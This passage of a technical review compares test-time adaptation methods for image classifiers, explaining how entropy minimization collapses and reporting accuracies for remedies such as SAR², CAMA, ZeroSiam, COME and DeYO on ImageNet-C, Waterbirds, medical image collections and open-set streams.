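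These penalties would discourage correct features if applied directly to batches from a class-ordered stream. If a batch contains only ducks, its pictures should have similar features, and the average of those features should resemble a duck. SAR² therefore applies the penalties to class averages. It groups the pictures in a batch by predicted class, averages the features in each group, and takes the averages for absent classes from a stored bank that it updates as data arrive. Each class counts once, however many pictures it has. The penalties begin once the bank covers 100 classes.

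The full loss is

S(x) E_sharp + α R_sharp + β I_sharp

where I is the inequity, α and β set the strength of the penalties, and "sharp" means that SAR² displaces the weights separately for each term before computing its gradient. Accuracies on ImageNet-C at severity level 5 were:

| Test | Network | DeYO (%) | SAR (%) | SAR² (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class order | ResNet-50, group norm | 43.9 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
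| Class order | Vision transformer | 62.3 | 58.0 | 64.6 |
| One image at a time | ResNet-50, group norm | 44.4 | 34.5 | 53.8 |
| One image at a time | Vision transformer | 64.4 | 56.3 | 67.4 |
| Mixed corruptions | ResNet-50, group norm | 38.6 | 38.3 | 43.3 |
| Mixed corruptions | Vision transformer | 59.4 | 57.1 | 61.2 |
| 15 corruptions in succession, class order | ResNet-50, group norm | 9.7 | 27.4 | 49.3 |
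| 15 corruptions in succession, class order | Vision transformer | 43.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |

SAR² removed SAR's losses in class order. The ResNet-50 reached 54.0% on elastic distortion and 56.1% on snow, and the reset never fired. Over a long sequence of successive corruptions, SAR left the ResNet-50 below its source accuracy, while SAR² kept it well above. SAR² is slower, taking 226 seconds for 50,000 images, or 163 seconds in a faster, slightly less accurate version. It also used learning rates four to five times as high as SAR's, so the penalties may not account for the whole gain.

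Averaged over the first three tests in the table, the transformer's accuracy was 57.1% with SAR alone, 62.8% with SAR and the redundancy penalty, 61.1% with SAR and the inequity penalty, and 64.4% with SAR and both penalties.

Other experiments in *Adapt in the Wild* suggest that correcting the features matters more than flatness, at least for the ResNet-50. With images in random order, reducing redundancy without entropy minimization raised the model's accuracy from 30.6% to 49.1%. Adding Tent's loss raised it only to 50.7%.

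Niu and colleagues also applied the two penalties for a few steps on a random batch before adaptation began. When images with Gaussian noise were presented in class order, six such steps raised Tent's later accuracy from 2.6% to 33.5%, without any sharpness-aware step. The better starting point apparently kept plain entropy minimization from collapsing, though the same steps may also have made the source model more accurate.

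Tent often collapses onto the class that the source model already favored. In at least five of the eight cases that Niu and colleagues list, it collapsed onto the class that the average features most resembled before adaptation. For the ResNet-50 on fog, that class was again geyser.

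## Remedies that balance the predicted classes or change the loss

If a model tends to collapse onto a class it already predicts too often, a method can counter that tendency directly while still learning from every image. It can change the loss so that predicting the same class for every image no longer scores well, reduce the influence of the over-predicted class, or limit how confident predictions become.

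### The diversity term of information maximization

Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, introduced SHOT, which adapts a source model to an unlabelled dataset over several passes. Its loss, called information maximization, adds one term to Tent's:

L = (1/B) Σ_i H(p_i) − H(p̄)

Here p_i is the prediction for picture i and p̄ is the average prediction. The first term lowers the entropy of each p_i, and the second, the diversity term, keeps p̄ spread over the classes.

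In the earlier example of one picture each of a duck, a gull and an owl, a classifier that is certain and always right has a loss of 0 − ln 3 = −1.10, the lowest possible value. A classifier that is certain of "gull" every time has a loss of 0 − 0 = 0, the highest possible value, because the entropy of the average prediction is never below the average entropy of the predictions. Under Tent's loss, the two classifiers tied for the best score.

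Like Tent, SHOT freezes the last layer, but it trains all the parameters in the earlier layers. On Office-Home, the source models averaged 60.2% accuracy. Minimizing entropy alone reduced this to 55.5%, and adding the diversity term raised it to 70.5%. In VisDA-C, the training images are computer renderings and the test images are photographs. There, minimizing entropy alone raised accuracy from 46.6% to 63.3%, and adding the diversity term raised it to 80.4%.

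The diversity term replaces the assumption that low entropy means high accuracy with the assumption that all classes are about equally common. If 65% of the pictures in a two-class set are gulls, a perfect classifier has a loss of −0.65, while one that confidently mislabels enough gulls to get an even split has a lower loss of −0.69. The loss also doesn't depend on which cluster is matched to which class. With three equally common classes, a classifier that calls every duck a gull, every gull an owl and every owl a duck has the same loss as a perfect one, −1.10.

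Liang and colleagues acknowledge that features can be matched to the wrong class. They therefore average the features for each class, weighting each picture by its predicted probability, and relabel every picture by the nearest average. Adding these labels to the training raised accuracy on Office-Home to 71.8%. Relabelling can replace a confident but wrong prediction if the picture's features lie closer to another class's average, but the averages still depend on the model's predictions.

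### Equal influence for each predicted class

Nielen and colleagues keep the entropy loss and change only how much each picture counts. They divide its entropy by how often the model has recently predicted that picture's class:

L = (1/B) Σ_i H(p_i) / (C · P(ŷ_i))

Here ŷ_i is the predicted class, and P is a running estimate of the share of predictions in each class. P starts at 1/C for every class. With each batch, it becomes α times its old value plus 1 − α times the shares in the new batch, with α = 0.9 by default.

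Suppose a model labels 85% of tissue images "normal" and 15% "tumour". Each "normal" image gets a weight of 1 / (2 × 0.85) = 0.59, and each "tumour" image gets 1 / (2 × 0.15) = 3.33. Among 100 images, the 85 labelled "normal" then have a total weight of 50, and so do the 15 labelled "tumour". In the earlier calculation, which added a number b to every gull logit, a 65% share of "gull" labels led to collapse. With this weighting, the two classes' pushes on b cancel, so b stays at 0.

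Equal weighting doesn't guarantee equal influence on the updates to a real network. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) studies networks that label each pixel as foreground or background, and finds that the larger predicted region can dominate the update in the same way. It notes that the outcome also depends on how strongly each pixel's output responds to changes in the shared parameters.

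On ImageNet-C at severity level 5, Nielen and colleagues measured the following accuracies for a ResNet-50 with group normalization:

| Method | Random order (%) | Class order (%) | Mixed corruptions (%) | One image at a time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 31.4 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Tent | 32.2 | 30.3 | 32.1 | 30.8 |
| SAR | 36.7 | 37.8 | 38.5 | 35.8 |
| DeYO | 44.1 | 44.1 | 39.4 | 43.9 |
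| Reweighting, α = 0.9 | 48.8 | 38.2 | 41.4 | 38.3 |
| Reweighting, α = 0.99 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 43.0 | 41.6 |

With samples in random order, reweighting added 18.3 points to the source accuracy, compared with 5.3 for SAR and less than 1 for Tent. On fog, the initial skew disappeared by about the 400th batch. The higher α helps because a batch of 64 contains few of the 1,000 classes, so a short memory gives a poor estimate of the class shares.

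The method is weaker when the true classes are unbalanced or the images arrive grouped by class. Suppose a two-class stream reaches a long run of ducks, and the model labels 95% of them correctly. The correct predictions get a weight of 0.53 and the errors a weight of 10, so the 5% it mislabels have half the total influence. With α at 0.9, a vision transformer reached 64.4% in random order but 42.2% in class order, below Tent's 53.0%. Increasing α to 0.99 raised the class-order result to 56.2%. With one image at a time and no running average, every image has the same weight, and the method is just Tent with a smaller loss.

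Reweighting therefore also assumes that the classes are about equally common, at least over the span of its running average. It can correct some confident errors because tumours still on the correct side of the boundary count for more in the loss. Their updates to the shared parameters can move similar tumours that have crossed the boundary back to the correct side. But if the model mistakes as many ducks for gulls as gulls for ducks, the predicted shares are even, every loss weight is 1, and the errors spread as they would under Tent.

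#### ROID

An earlier method, ROID, from *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023), also weights images for diversity, favoring those whose predictions differ from the recent average. It keeps mixing the source weights back into the adapted model to limit drift. With a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, ROID reduced the error from 60.2% to 45.0%, compared with 54.5% for Tent, 51.7% for SAR and 49.8% for EATA.

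ROID's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of stream. In Nielen and colleagues' tests, the group-normalized ResNet-50 reached 46.8% with ROID in random order but 2.7% in class order. The transformer, also with ROID, reached 86.4% in class order, far more than with any other method. ROID's prior correction probably contributed to that result by shifting predictions towards the classes that currently appear common. This helps when a batch contains one class that the model mostly recognizes, but the correction can't verify that the class it favors is the right one.

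### Aligning the average prediction with CAMA

The diversity term works poorly close to collapse. Kang and Guo point out that when all predictions in a batch are nearly identical, the two terms of information maximization cancel, whatever the predictions are. The loss then stays near 0 and does almost nothing to move predictions away from the dominant class.

Their method, CAMA, adapts CLIP-type models by comparing the average prediction with a reference distribution π:

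L = (1/B) Σ_i H(p_i) + λ Σ_k p̄_k ln(p̄_k / π_k)

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the average prediction equals the reference and grows as the two differ more. If π is uniform and λ is 1, the full expression is information maximization plus a constant. CAMA's protection comes from setting λ above 1.

For example, suppose there are two classes, the reference is even, and λ = 2. If the model is certain that every picture is a "gull", the loss is 0 + 2 ln 2 = 1.39. If it is undecided about every picture, the loss is 0.69, and if it is certain about every picture but assigns half to each class, the loss is 0. Moving away from "gull" lowers the loss even when all predictions are identical. Kang and Guo prove more generally that, for identical predictions and λ above 1, the only minimum is a sharpened copy of π, which gives every class some probability. With λ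 below 1, every minimum puts all the probability on one class.

CAMA sets π and λ on the first few batches, before it changes any weights:

1. For each picture, rank the classes and give them scores of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, scaled to add up to 1.
2. Average these scores over the pictures and even them out slightly to get π.
3. Set λ so that the gradients of the entropy term and the alignment term have about the same size.
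4. Reduce the part of λ above 1 if the batch is small compared with the number of classes.

Using ranks limits the effect of overconfidence. With three classes, a picture adds 0.55 to its top class whether the model gives that class a probability of 0.4 or 0.99. Step 4 shrinks λ − 1 by multiplying it by B / (B + C − 1). This factor is 0.96 for batches of 200 with 10 classes but only 0.06 for batches of 64 with 1,000 classes, where a single batch's average is mostly noise.

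After this, CAMA updates the scales and shifts in both the image and the text parts of the model. Average accuracies at severity level 5 for a CLIP model with a vision transformer were:

| Test set | Source (%) | Tent (%) | SAR (%) | CAMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 61.2 | 62.0 | 67.4 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 35.8 | 38.0 | 41.2 | 48.8 |
| ImageNet-C (5,000 images) | 24.5 | 25.2 | 29.7 | 34.9 |

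CAMA was the most accurate method in 20 of the 21 combinations of seven models and three test sets. Preventing collapse was not enough on its own. When Kang and Guo removed the information-maximization part and kept only the alignment, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell to 65.4%.

CAMA assumes that roughly how common each class is can be estimated from the class rankings in the first batches. Using the true class shares as the reference improved accuracy by less than 0.1 points, while using the model's average probabilities reduced it from 79.5% to 68.0% on CIFAR-10-C. This only partly tests the assumption, because the classes in CIFAR-10-C are equally common and a uniform reference would have been exactly right. When the classes arrive in long runs, CAMA needs a memory of earlier images.

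Alignment can correct confident errors that assign too many inputs to one class and too few to others. On the noise corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, alignment raised accuracy from 44.7% to 71.3%, while Tent reduced accuracy to 24.0%. Alignment has no effect on errors that leave the class totals unchanged.

### Two predictions from one picture in ZeroSiam

ZeroSiam needs no assumption about how common the classes are. Chen and colleagues designed it to block the two shortcuts they had identified, larger logits and a shared dominant class. For each picture it does the following:

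1. Compute the features and pass them through the last layer as usual. The result p is the prediction that counts.
2. Pass the same features through an extra linear layer, which at first leaves them unchanged, and then through the same last layer. Call the result q.
3. Lower the entropy of q plus a penalty for the difference between q and p, treating p as fixed. The update changes the extra layer and the normalization scales and shifts.

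The penalty is Σ_k (q_k − p_k) ln(q_k / p_k). If p is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), its entropy is 0.898. Sharpening q from p to (0.68, 0.24, 0.08) lowers its entropy to 0.807 and adds a penalty of 0.028, so the loss, which is their sum, falls from 0.898 to 0.835. Sharpening q to (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) lowers its entropy to 0.375 but adds a penalty of 0.541, so the loss rises to 0.916. The penalty therefore lets the second prediction, q, become only a little sharper than the first, p.

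The formula doesn't rule out giving every picture the same label. If both p and q are certain of "gull" for every picture, the entropy and the penalty are both 0, so protection against this has to come from the path that the updates take. Chen and colleagues argue that a simple linear layer learns shortcuts quickly, which separates q from p and activates the penalty. As evidence, they report that the extra layer moved further from its starting point when the stream was more unbalanced. They also prove, under additional assumptions, that the updates settle at an entropy above zero.

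But an extra layer helps even if it learns nothing. On a vision transformer with images in class order, Tent reached 47.3% accuracy, ZeroSiam reached 64.1%, and a version of ZeroSiam with a fixed, slightly random layer reached 60.7%. The benefit seems to come more from the difference between the two predictions than from what the layer absorbs.

ZeroSiam raised accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity level 5 from 29.0% to 52.9%, averaged over five networks, when images arrived in class order. Tent reached 30.9% and DeYO 43.1%. With the group-normalized ResNet-50, ZeroSiam averaged 48.6% in random order and 51.6% in class order. In separate tests, Nielen and colleagues' reweighting did slightly better in random order and worse in class order. ZeroSiam took 193 seconds to process 50,000 images, the same as Tent and about half as long as SAR.

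Chen and colleagues also adapted each network only on the images it had initially misclassified, then tested it on the full set. Tent lowered average accuracy from 29.0% to 21.7%, while ZeroSiam raised it to 52.0%. Tent had done much better in a similar experiment by Press and colleagues, but the noise was milder. Wrong predictions under severe corruption apparently still carry useful information about it, provided that something keeps the model from collapsing.

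ZeroSiam assumes that most changes a single linear layer can make are shortcuts. Its penalty ties q to p but provides no information about the correct class, so it can only slow the spread of a confident error. Any correction has to come from the entropy term, when similar images pull each other back across the decision boundary.

### Leaving room for uncertainty with COME

Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, replaced the class probabilities in the entropy loss with a list that has one more entry, for "don't know". With S = Σ exp(z_j), the entries are

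b_k = (exp(z_k) − 1) / S for each class, and u = C / S

COME's entries add up to 1. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the ordinary probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. COME's entries are 0.58, 0.15 and 0 for the classes and 0.27 for "don't know". The model can lower the entropy of this list by shifting weight onto one class or onto "don't know".

The second change removes the benefit of larger logits. COME divides the logit vector by its length and multiplies it by the same length, but treats the second length as a constant when computing the gradient. The model can then lower the loss by turning the vector towards one class, but not by making it longer. Turning a three-class logit vector with the same length as (2, 1, 0) cannot raise any class's probability above 0.89.

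On ImageNet-C at severity level 5, COME raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 52.8% to 61.2% when added to Tent and from 54.2% to 64.2% when added to SAR. An ablation with Tent separates the two changes:

| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Worst corruption (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 52.8 | 10.6 |
| With the "don't know" entry | 52.7 | 10.4 |
| With the limit on logit length | 60.9 | 25.5 |
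| With both | 61.2 | 51.7 |

Nearly all of the average gain comes from the limit on logit length. The "don't know" entry matters for the worst corruption, and only when combined with the limit.

Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on confidence that depends on the source model's uncertainty u₀ about the picture. If adaptation changes u by at most δ, the largest class probability is at most

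1 / (1 + (C − 1) exp(−C / (u₀ − δ)))

For two classes with u₀ = 1 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.88. With 1,000 classes, the exponent is −1,000 or lower whenever u₀ is at most 1, so the bound is indistinguishable from 1. The theorem therefore can't explain the results on ImageNet-C.

COME relies on the assumption that the length of the source model's logits indicates how certain the model should become. This assumption suits some networks better than others. In Chen and colleagues' tests, which combined COME with DeYO, the group-normalized ResNet-50 stayed at about its source accuracy on data in random order. COME mainly stops uncertain errors from becoming confident, and it can't correct errors that are already confident. For example, if an image of a landbird on a lake starts with long logits pointing to "waterbird", it keeps them.

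### Masking, energy and calibration

Ranked entropy minimization trains the model on copies of a picture that hide progressively more of the object. Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, found that both error and entropy rose on ImageNet-C as they masked more of the patches that a vision transformer attends to most. Their method trains the prediction for each masked copy to match those for less masked ones. A second loss term lowers the entropy of a less masked copy unless it is already below that of a more masked one by a set margin. Over 15 corruptions in succession, the method cut error from 55.8% to 39.2%, while Tent reached 51.0% and SAR 45.2%.

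The method assumes that hiding the object makes a prediction worse. But when a landbird is pictured on a lake, hiding the bird leaves the water visible, so the model may become more certain of "waterbird". The second term would then lower the entropy of the original wrong prediction and strengthen the error.

*Rethinking Entropy in Test-Time Adaptation* instead adds a term based on energy, which it uses to measure how unlike the training data an input is. This term adjusts the model so that the test images become more likely under its learned distribution, on the assumption that the model is more reliable on such images. The full loss also includes the ordinary training loss with the predicted class as the label, so the model still trains on the wrong label when it makes a confident error.

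*Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* introduces EATA-C, a calibrated version of EATA that compares the full network with a smaller one made by randomly skipping some of its layers. EATA-C trains the smaller network to match a blend of the two predictions. It also lowers entropy where their predicted classes agree and raises it where they disagree. On ImageNet-C at severity level 5, with the corruptions presented one after another, a vision transformer reached 66.7% accuracy with EATA-C, compared with 62.6% with EATA, and its calibration error fell from 14.6% to 5.1%. With a batch-normalized ResNet-50, accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, but calibration error fell from 14.3% to 5.7%.

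EATA-C keeps EATA's entropy threshold, so it still relies on the link between entropy and accuracy, and it also uses agreement between the networks. Raising entropy where the networks disagree can reduce the model's confidence in an unstable error. But if both networks rely on the water in the background, they agree on "waterbird", and the update makes the model more certain of that prediction.

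## What the remedies achieve when the shift is not a corruption

Researchers developed and compared most of these remedies on ImageNet-C and the CIFAR corruption sets. Fewer tests cover reversed cues, new hospitals, drawings or unseen classes, and in some of those tests the unadapted model beats most of the remedies.

### Reversed cues

*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* compares the methods on Waterbirds, where the background misleads the model, and ColoredMNIST, where the colour does. The table gives accuracy on the whole test set and on the group where the model is least accurate.

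| Method | Waterbirds, all (%) | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | ColoredMNIST, all (%) | ColoredMNIST, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 83.2 | 64.9 | 63.4 | 20.1 |
| Tent | 83.0 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 9.8 |
| EATA | 82.4 | 52.4 | 60.8 | 18.0 |
| SAR | 82.6 | 53.4 | 58.4 | 12.4 |
| DeYO | 87.4 | 73.9 | 78.2 | 67.4 |

Tent, EATA and SAR did worse than no adaptation on the worst group in each dataset. On Waterbirds, they lowered accuracy by 11 to 13 points on that group but by less than one point on the whole test set.

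Part of the loss may come from re-estimating the normalization statistics from the test batch, as these methods do. The paper gives no result for that step alone. But DeYO also re-estimates the statistics, and it gained 9 points in the same group.

Filtering by entropy couldn't prevent the loss. EATA's usual threshold of 0.4 × ln C is 0.28 for two classes, so it keeps every prediction with a top probability above about 0.92. According to the paper, models for these simple two-class tasks are nearly certain about most images, so the filter removes little. It removes the least confident predictions, but in the worst group of Waterbirds the most confident quarter was the least accurate.

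In an ablation on Waterbirds, adding an entropy threshold to Tent changed worst-group accuracy from 55.3% to 54.9%. Adding one to DeYO's shape test, without any weights, lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 62.6%. With all the weights, the threshold lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 73.1%, so DeYO would have done better here without it.

SAR steers the weights toward regions where the entropy is flat, but this doesn't help either, because the entropy can be just as flat around a model that relies on the lake in the background as around one that recognizes the bird.

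#### DeYO's dependence on shape

DeYO was the only method to exceed the 50% expected from guessing in the worst group of ColoredMNIST. But ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds both almost perfectly fit its assumption that shape determines the class. In ColoredMNIST, the digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other. Shuffling patches of the image destroys the digit's shape but keeps its misleading colour, just as in Waterbirds it breaks up the bird but keeps the background.

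DeYO's results also depended on how it altered the picture. With changes that keep the object whole, such as rotation and altered contrast, worst-group accuracy was 4.2% on ColoredMNIST and 60.8% on Waterbirds, below the source model on both. With shuffled patches, it was 65.5% and 74.2%. Covering the centre of the picture did about as well as shuffling on Waterbirds (75.0%), where the bird is always in the middle.

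The gain therefore comes from selecting images by their dependence on shape, not from comparing two versions of an image as such. The same test would favour the wrong images if texture were the reliable cue and shape the misleading one, a case that neither dataset includes.

### Medical images

Hospitals rarely send each other foggy pictures. Their images differ in stains, scanners and patients, and Nielen and colleagues tested the methods on four collections with such differences:

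- Camelyon has 455,954 images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals.
- Histopantum has 281,142 tissue images from four kinds of cancer, so the tissue itself changes along with its appearance.
- MammoBench has 14,529 mammograms from five sources, labelled normal or abnormal.
- GliomaMRI has 1,146 three-dimensional brain scans from three sources, with three types of tumour.

For Camelyon, they trained a separate model on each hospital and adapted it to each of the others, which gives 20 source–target pairs. They did the same with the cancer types in Histopantum, which gives 12. The other two collections are small, so for these they trained on all sources but one and adapted the model to the one left out. After each adaptation, they measured balanced accuracy on a held-out 20% of the target images.

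The table gives these accuracies for the ResNets, along with the average change for both types of network. "Reweighting" is Nielen and colleagues' own method, which gives less weight to the classes the model predicts most often.

| Method | Histopantum (%) | MammoBench (%) | Camelyon (%) | GliomaMRI (%) | Average change, ResNet | Average change, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 86.6 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 42.9 | – | – |
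| Tent | 88.5 | 58.8 | 87.9 | 44.3 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| SAR | 86.6 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 44.2 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| ROID | 87.2 | 56.6 | 94.8 | 44.4 | +1.7 | +2.3 |
| DeYO | 76.1 | 60.9 | 92.7 | – | −0.9 | +2.0 |
| Reweighting | 89.9 | 62.7 | 96.5 | 44.0 | +4.2 | +2.6 |

SAR was stable and did no harm, but it barely improved the models. It left the ResNets' accuracy unchanged on three of the four collections and the transformers' accuracy unchanged on all four, with no variation between runs.

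SAR's reset is a likely reason. Niu and colleagues chose its entropy limit of 0.2 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A two-class model that usually gives its top class a probability above 0.95 would trigger the reset after almost every update. Nielen and colleagues ran the earlier methods with their default settings, which fits this explanation, but they don't report how often the reset occurred.

Tent raised the average on Camelyon by half a point, but on some hospital pairs it did no better than guessing. Reweighting never failed this way, and its lowest results on individual pairs were far above Tent's.

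More than half of reweighting's total gain with the ResNets came from Camelyon. On the brain scans, it gained 1.1 points with the ResNets, which is about as large as the variation between runs, and lost 0.7 points with the transformer. There may have been little useful structure for adaptation to recover on these scans, because the ResNets scored only 45% to 52% even on held-out scans from the sources they had trained on.

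DeYO's average change of −0.9 includes GliomaMRI as zero change, because DeYO shuffles flat images and can't run on three-dimensional scans. Over the three collections where it ran, the average change was −1.2. Nearly all of this comes from Histopantum, where the ResNets lost 10.5 points.

The results only partly support the expectation that a shape test will fail on tissue images, where a correct diagnosis can depend on fine texture. DeYO gained more than 5 points on Camelyon and slightly improved the transformers on Histopantum, and both datasets consist of tissue images.

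#### Better labels without a better ranking

Nielen and colleagues also measured ROC-AUC, the share of tumour–normal pairs in which the tumour image gets the higher tumour score. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on the score threshold that separates the two classes.

No method raised the average ROC-AUC by more than one point. On Camelyon, reweighting raised the ResNets' accuracy by 9.1 points but their ROC-AUC only from 97.0% to 98.8%. Tent raised accuracy slightly and lowered ROC-AUC to 93.9%. The unadapted models already ranked most tumour images above most normal ones, so at least part of their error came from a badly placed decision boundary.

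Nielen and colleagues attribute the small changes to the entropy objective, which pushes every prediction towards certainty, including the wrong ones. This can raise accuracy if more images end up on the correct side of the decision boundary. But the ranking gets worse when wrong predictions become as certain as right ones, which matters in a hospital that uses the scores to decide which images a doctor should check first.

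### Drawings and other styles

Changes of style are kinder to entropy minimization. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* reports results on ImageNet-R and on VisDA-2021, which combines images from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects. With one image at a time, the accuracies were:

| Method | ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 (%) | ImageNet-R, transformer (%) | VisDA-2021, ResNet-50 (%) | VisDA-2021, transformer (%) |
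|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 40.8 | 43.1 | 43.5 | 44.3 |
| Tent | 44.3 | 50.4 | 43.9 | 50.4 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 46.7 | 43.9 | 47.9 |
| SAR | 43.1 | 52.0 | 43.8 | 51.2 |
| DeYO | 48.4 | 60.3 | 45.9 | 58.7 |

Every method at least matched the source model here, but EATA never beat Tent, so its filter brought no visible benefit. DeYO's lead is plausible because a drawing often keeps an object's outline even when it loses the colour and texture. DeYO's gain depends heavily on the network. On VisDA-2021, it improved the transformer by 14.4 points and the ResNet by 2.4, although the two started within a point of each other.

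*When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026), a newer comparison, is less encouraging. It covers 90 simulated deployments on DomainNet-126, a smaller, 126-class version of DomainNet, with varying source and target styles, class mixes and image orders. For each deployment, it measures five options: leaving the model unchanged, re-estimating the normalization statistics, Tent, DeYO and ROID.

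Leaving the model unadapted was the best option in 45.6% of the deployments. Using the labels to pick the best option every time would have lowered the error by an average of only 1.9 points compared with never adapting. These streams include correlated images, which strongly favoured the unadapted model, so the result is compatible with DeYO's gains on ImageNet-R, but those gains depend heavily on the test conditions.

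### Unseen classes

When some images belong to no known class, an adapted model has to classify the known ones correctly and be less confident about the rest. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, measured both abilities. Along with Tent and SAR, they tested three methods made for this situation:

- **OSTTA** skips images on which the model's confidence drops after an update.
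- **UniEnt** compares each image with typical features of the known classes, then lowers entropy on images that look known and raises it on the others.
- **SoTTA** learns only from high-confidence predictions, which it keeps in a memory.

Half of the images in each batch came from unknown classes and had the same severity-5 corruptions as the known ones. For CIFAR-10-C, the unknown images were house numbers. For ImageNet-C, they came from ImageNet-O, which contains objects that resemble ImageNet's classes but aren't among them. The detection score is the share of known–unknown pairs in which the model is more confident about the known image, so random guessing gives 50%.

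| Method | CIFAR-10-C, accuracy on known (%) | CIFAR-10-C, detection (%) | ImageNet-C, accuracy on known (%) | ImageNet-C, detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.7 | 77.9 | 18.2 | 43.5 |
| Tent | 85.3 | 70.0 | 5.6 | 42.7 |
| SAR | 85.5 | 80.9 | 26.3 | 41.0 |
| OSTTA | 85.1 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 43.0 |
| UniEnt | 84.6 | 87.2 | 35.5 | 50.1 |
| SoTTA | 86.3 | 68.1 | 3.9 | 47.1 |

On CIFAR-10-C, every method improved accuracy on the known classes, but Tent, OSTTA and SoTTA made unknown images harder to detect. SoTTA had the highest accuracy and the worst detection. Only SAR and UniEnt also improved detection.

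On ImageNet-C, none of the methods could detect the unknown classes. In most pairs of a known and an unknown image, the unadapted model was more confident about the unknown one. UniEnt had the best detection score but did no better than guessing. Some methods still raised accuracy substantially, and OSTTA more than doubled the unadapted model's accuracy.

Unseen classes aren't the main reason for Tent's low accuracy on ImageNet-C. Tent was run on all 15 corruptions in succession without a reset, and it reached only 9.6% even when the stream contained no unknown images. Adding unknown images lowered its accuracy by another 4 points. The table also understates how well SAR can work, because all the networks in it use batch normalization and Niu and colleagues designed SAR for networks without it.

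Unknown images reduced accuracy less when they resembled the known ones. When Li and Shelhamer replaced the house numbers with images from CIFAR-100-C, Tent's accuracy on known classes rose to 87.2%, close to the 87.9% it reached with no unknown images. But UniEnt's detection score fell to 81.5%, just ahead of SAR's 80.3%. The model may adapt to noise in much the same way from a corrupted tractor as from a corrupted truck, but the two are also hard to tell apart.

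#### What the filters let through

Li and Shelhamer measured how many unknown images each method's filter rejects when pictures of house numbers are mixed into CIFAR-10-C. SAR's entropy threshold rejected only 9% of the house numbers, so the model learned from the other 91%. OSTTA's rule rejected 53%, and UniEnt's rejected 77%.

Rejecting more unknown images also means rejecting more known ones. At the entropy threshold that best balanced rejecting unknown images with keeping known ones, UniEnt rejected 89.5% of the house numbers. But it accepted and correctly classified only 65.2% of the known images, compared with 84.7% when it rejected nothing. The accuracies in the table were measured without rejection, so they are higher than a system that rejects unknown images would achieve.

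Changing the output layer improved detection without any filter. A softmax output divides a total probability of 1 among the known classes, even for an image of an unknown class, such as a tractor. Li and Shelhamer replaced it with separate probabilities for each class, which can all be low at once. Tent's detection score on house numbers rose from 70.0% to 83.0%, and its accuracy on known classes stayed at 85.1%. However, they had to retrain the last layer on the original training data, which a user of test-time adaptation may not have.

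The share of unknown images in the stream also affects accuracy. On ImageNet-C, OSTTA's accuracy on known classes fell from 40.1% to 35.0% as that share rose from 25% to 75%. In one test in *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025), SoTTA's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 69.5% over the full range of shares tested, while UniEnt's fell by about one point.

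### Choosing a method and its settings without labels

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced TTAB, a benchmark that compares adaptation methods across several types of shift. No method handled every common type, even under favourable settings. The results also depended strongly on the model being adapted, and good settings were hard to find without labels because each update changes the model used on the next batch. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) notes that TTAB covers only methods that adapt to single batches or to a stream.

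DeYO's results on Waterbirds show that accuracy after adaptation depends on the source model. A second source model was trained for 200 rounds, using only images that passed the shape test after the first 50. Starting from this model instead of the original raised DeYO's worst-group accuracy from 74.2% to 77.7% and Tent's from 52.9% to 58.7%.

The settings behind DeYO's gains also varied by dataset. The researchers required a probability drop of 0.5 after shuffling on Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST, but 0.2 or 0.3 on the ImageNet sets. They multiplied the learning rate by five on Waterbirds and turned off the entropy threshold on ColoredMNIST. Someone with an unlabelled stream of bird pictures would have no accuracy figures to use in choosing these settings.

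The choice of shape threshold doesn't matter much. On Waterbirds, values from 0.2 to 0.7 gave a worst-group accuracy between 71.7% and 74.8%. DeYO did worse than the source model only at a threshold of 0, where its worst-group accuracy fell to 58.8%. The paper doesn't report Waterbirds results at the ordinary learning rate, so it is harder to judge how much of the gain comes from the learning rate.

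#### Substitutes for labels

Rusak and colleagues propose choosing all settings on four extra corruptions and applying those settings unchanged to other datasets. This works well when the new shift is another corruption. In Li and Shelhamer's tests, tuning on extra corruptions selected the same confidence thresholds as tuning on the test corruptions. It's less clear that settings chosen on noise suit a reversed background, where a step that would help under noise can strengthen the wrong cue.

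Entropy is a poor substitute for labels here, since a collapsed model has the lowest entropy of all. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for methods that outline organs and lesions in medical images. Performance was highly sensitive to the learning rate, the number of steps and the number of layers adapted. Methods that adjust these settings using entropy or prediction consistency were unstable from one medical centre to another.

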